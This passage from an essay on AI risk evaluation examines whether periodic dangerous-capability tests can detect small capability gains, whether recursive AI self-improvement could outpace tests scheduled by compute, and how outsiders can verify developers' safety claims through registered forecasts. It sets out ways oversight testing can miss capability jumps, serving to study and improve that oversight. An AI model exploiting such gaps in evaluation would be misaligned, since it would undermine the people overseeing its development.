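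Halving the steps again doesn't solve this, because each step needs a test that can detect the change, and a test with a few dozen tasks is too noisy to detect a rise from 15% to 17%. For some dangerous abilities, the developer has no rising score to follow.

The more serious objection is that the speed of progress may change between tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound risk confidently even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI systems will suddenly produce something far more powerful. Scheduling tests by compute does little to protect against this, and even scheduling them by effective compute would help only if the developer noticed the improvement in time.

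Outsiders also have trouble checking the premises. Cotra describes companies' safety claims as too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In the acceleration study, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

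Developers could improve the record of forecasts without revealing their training recipes. Before each large run, a developer could register the planned scale-up, its forecast for a fixed set of tests, and the upper limit it claims with an outside evaluator, who could publish the errors afterwards. Five companies that did this would collect backtests about five times as fast as one. But their errors would still share causes, such as the arrival of reasoning models, so the record would include few of the rare, industry-wide surprises that a margin most needs to cover.
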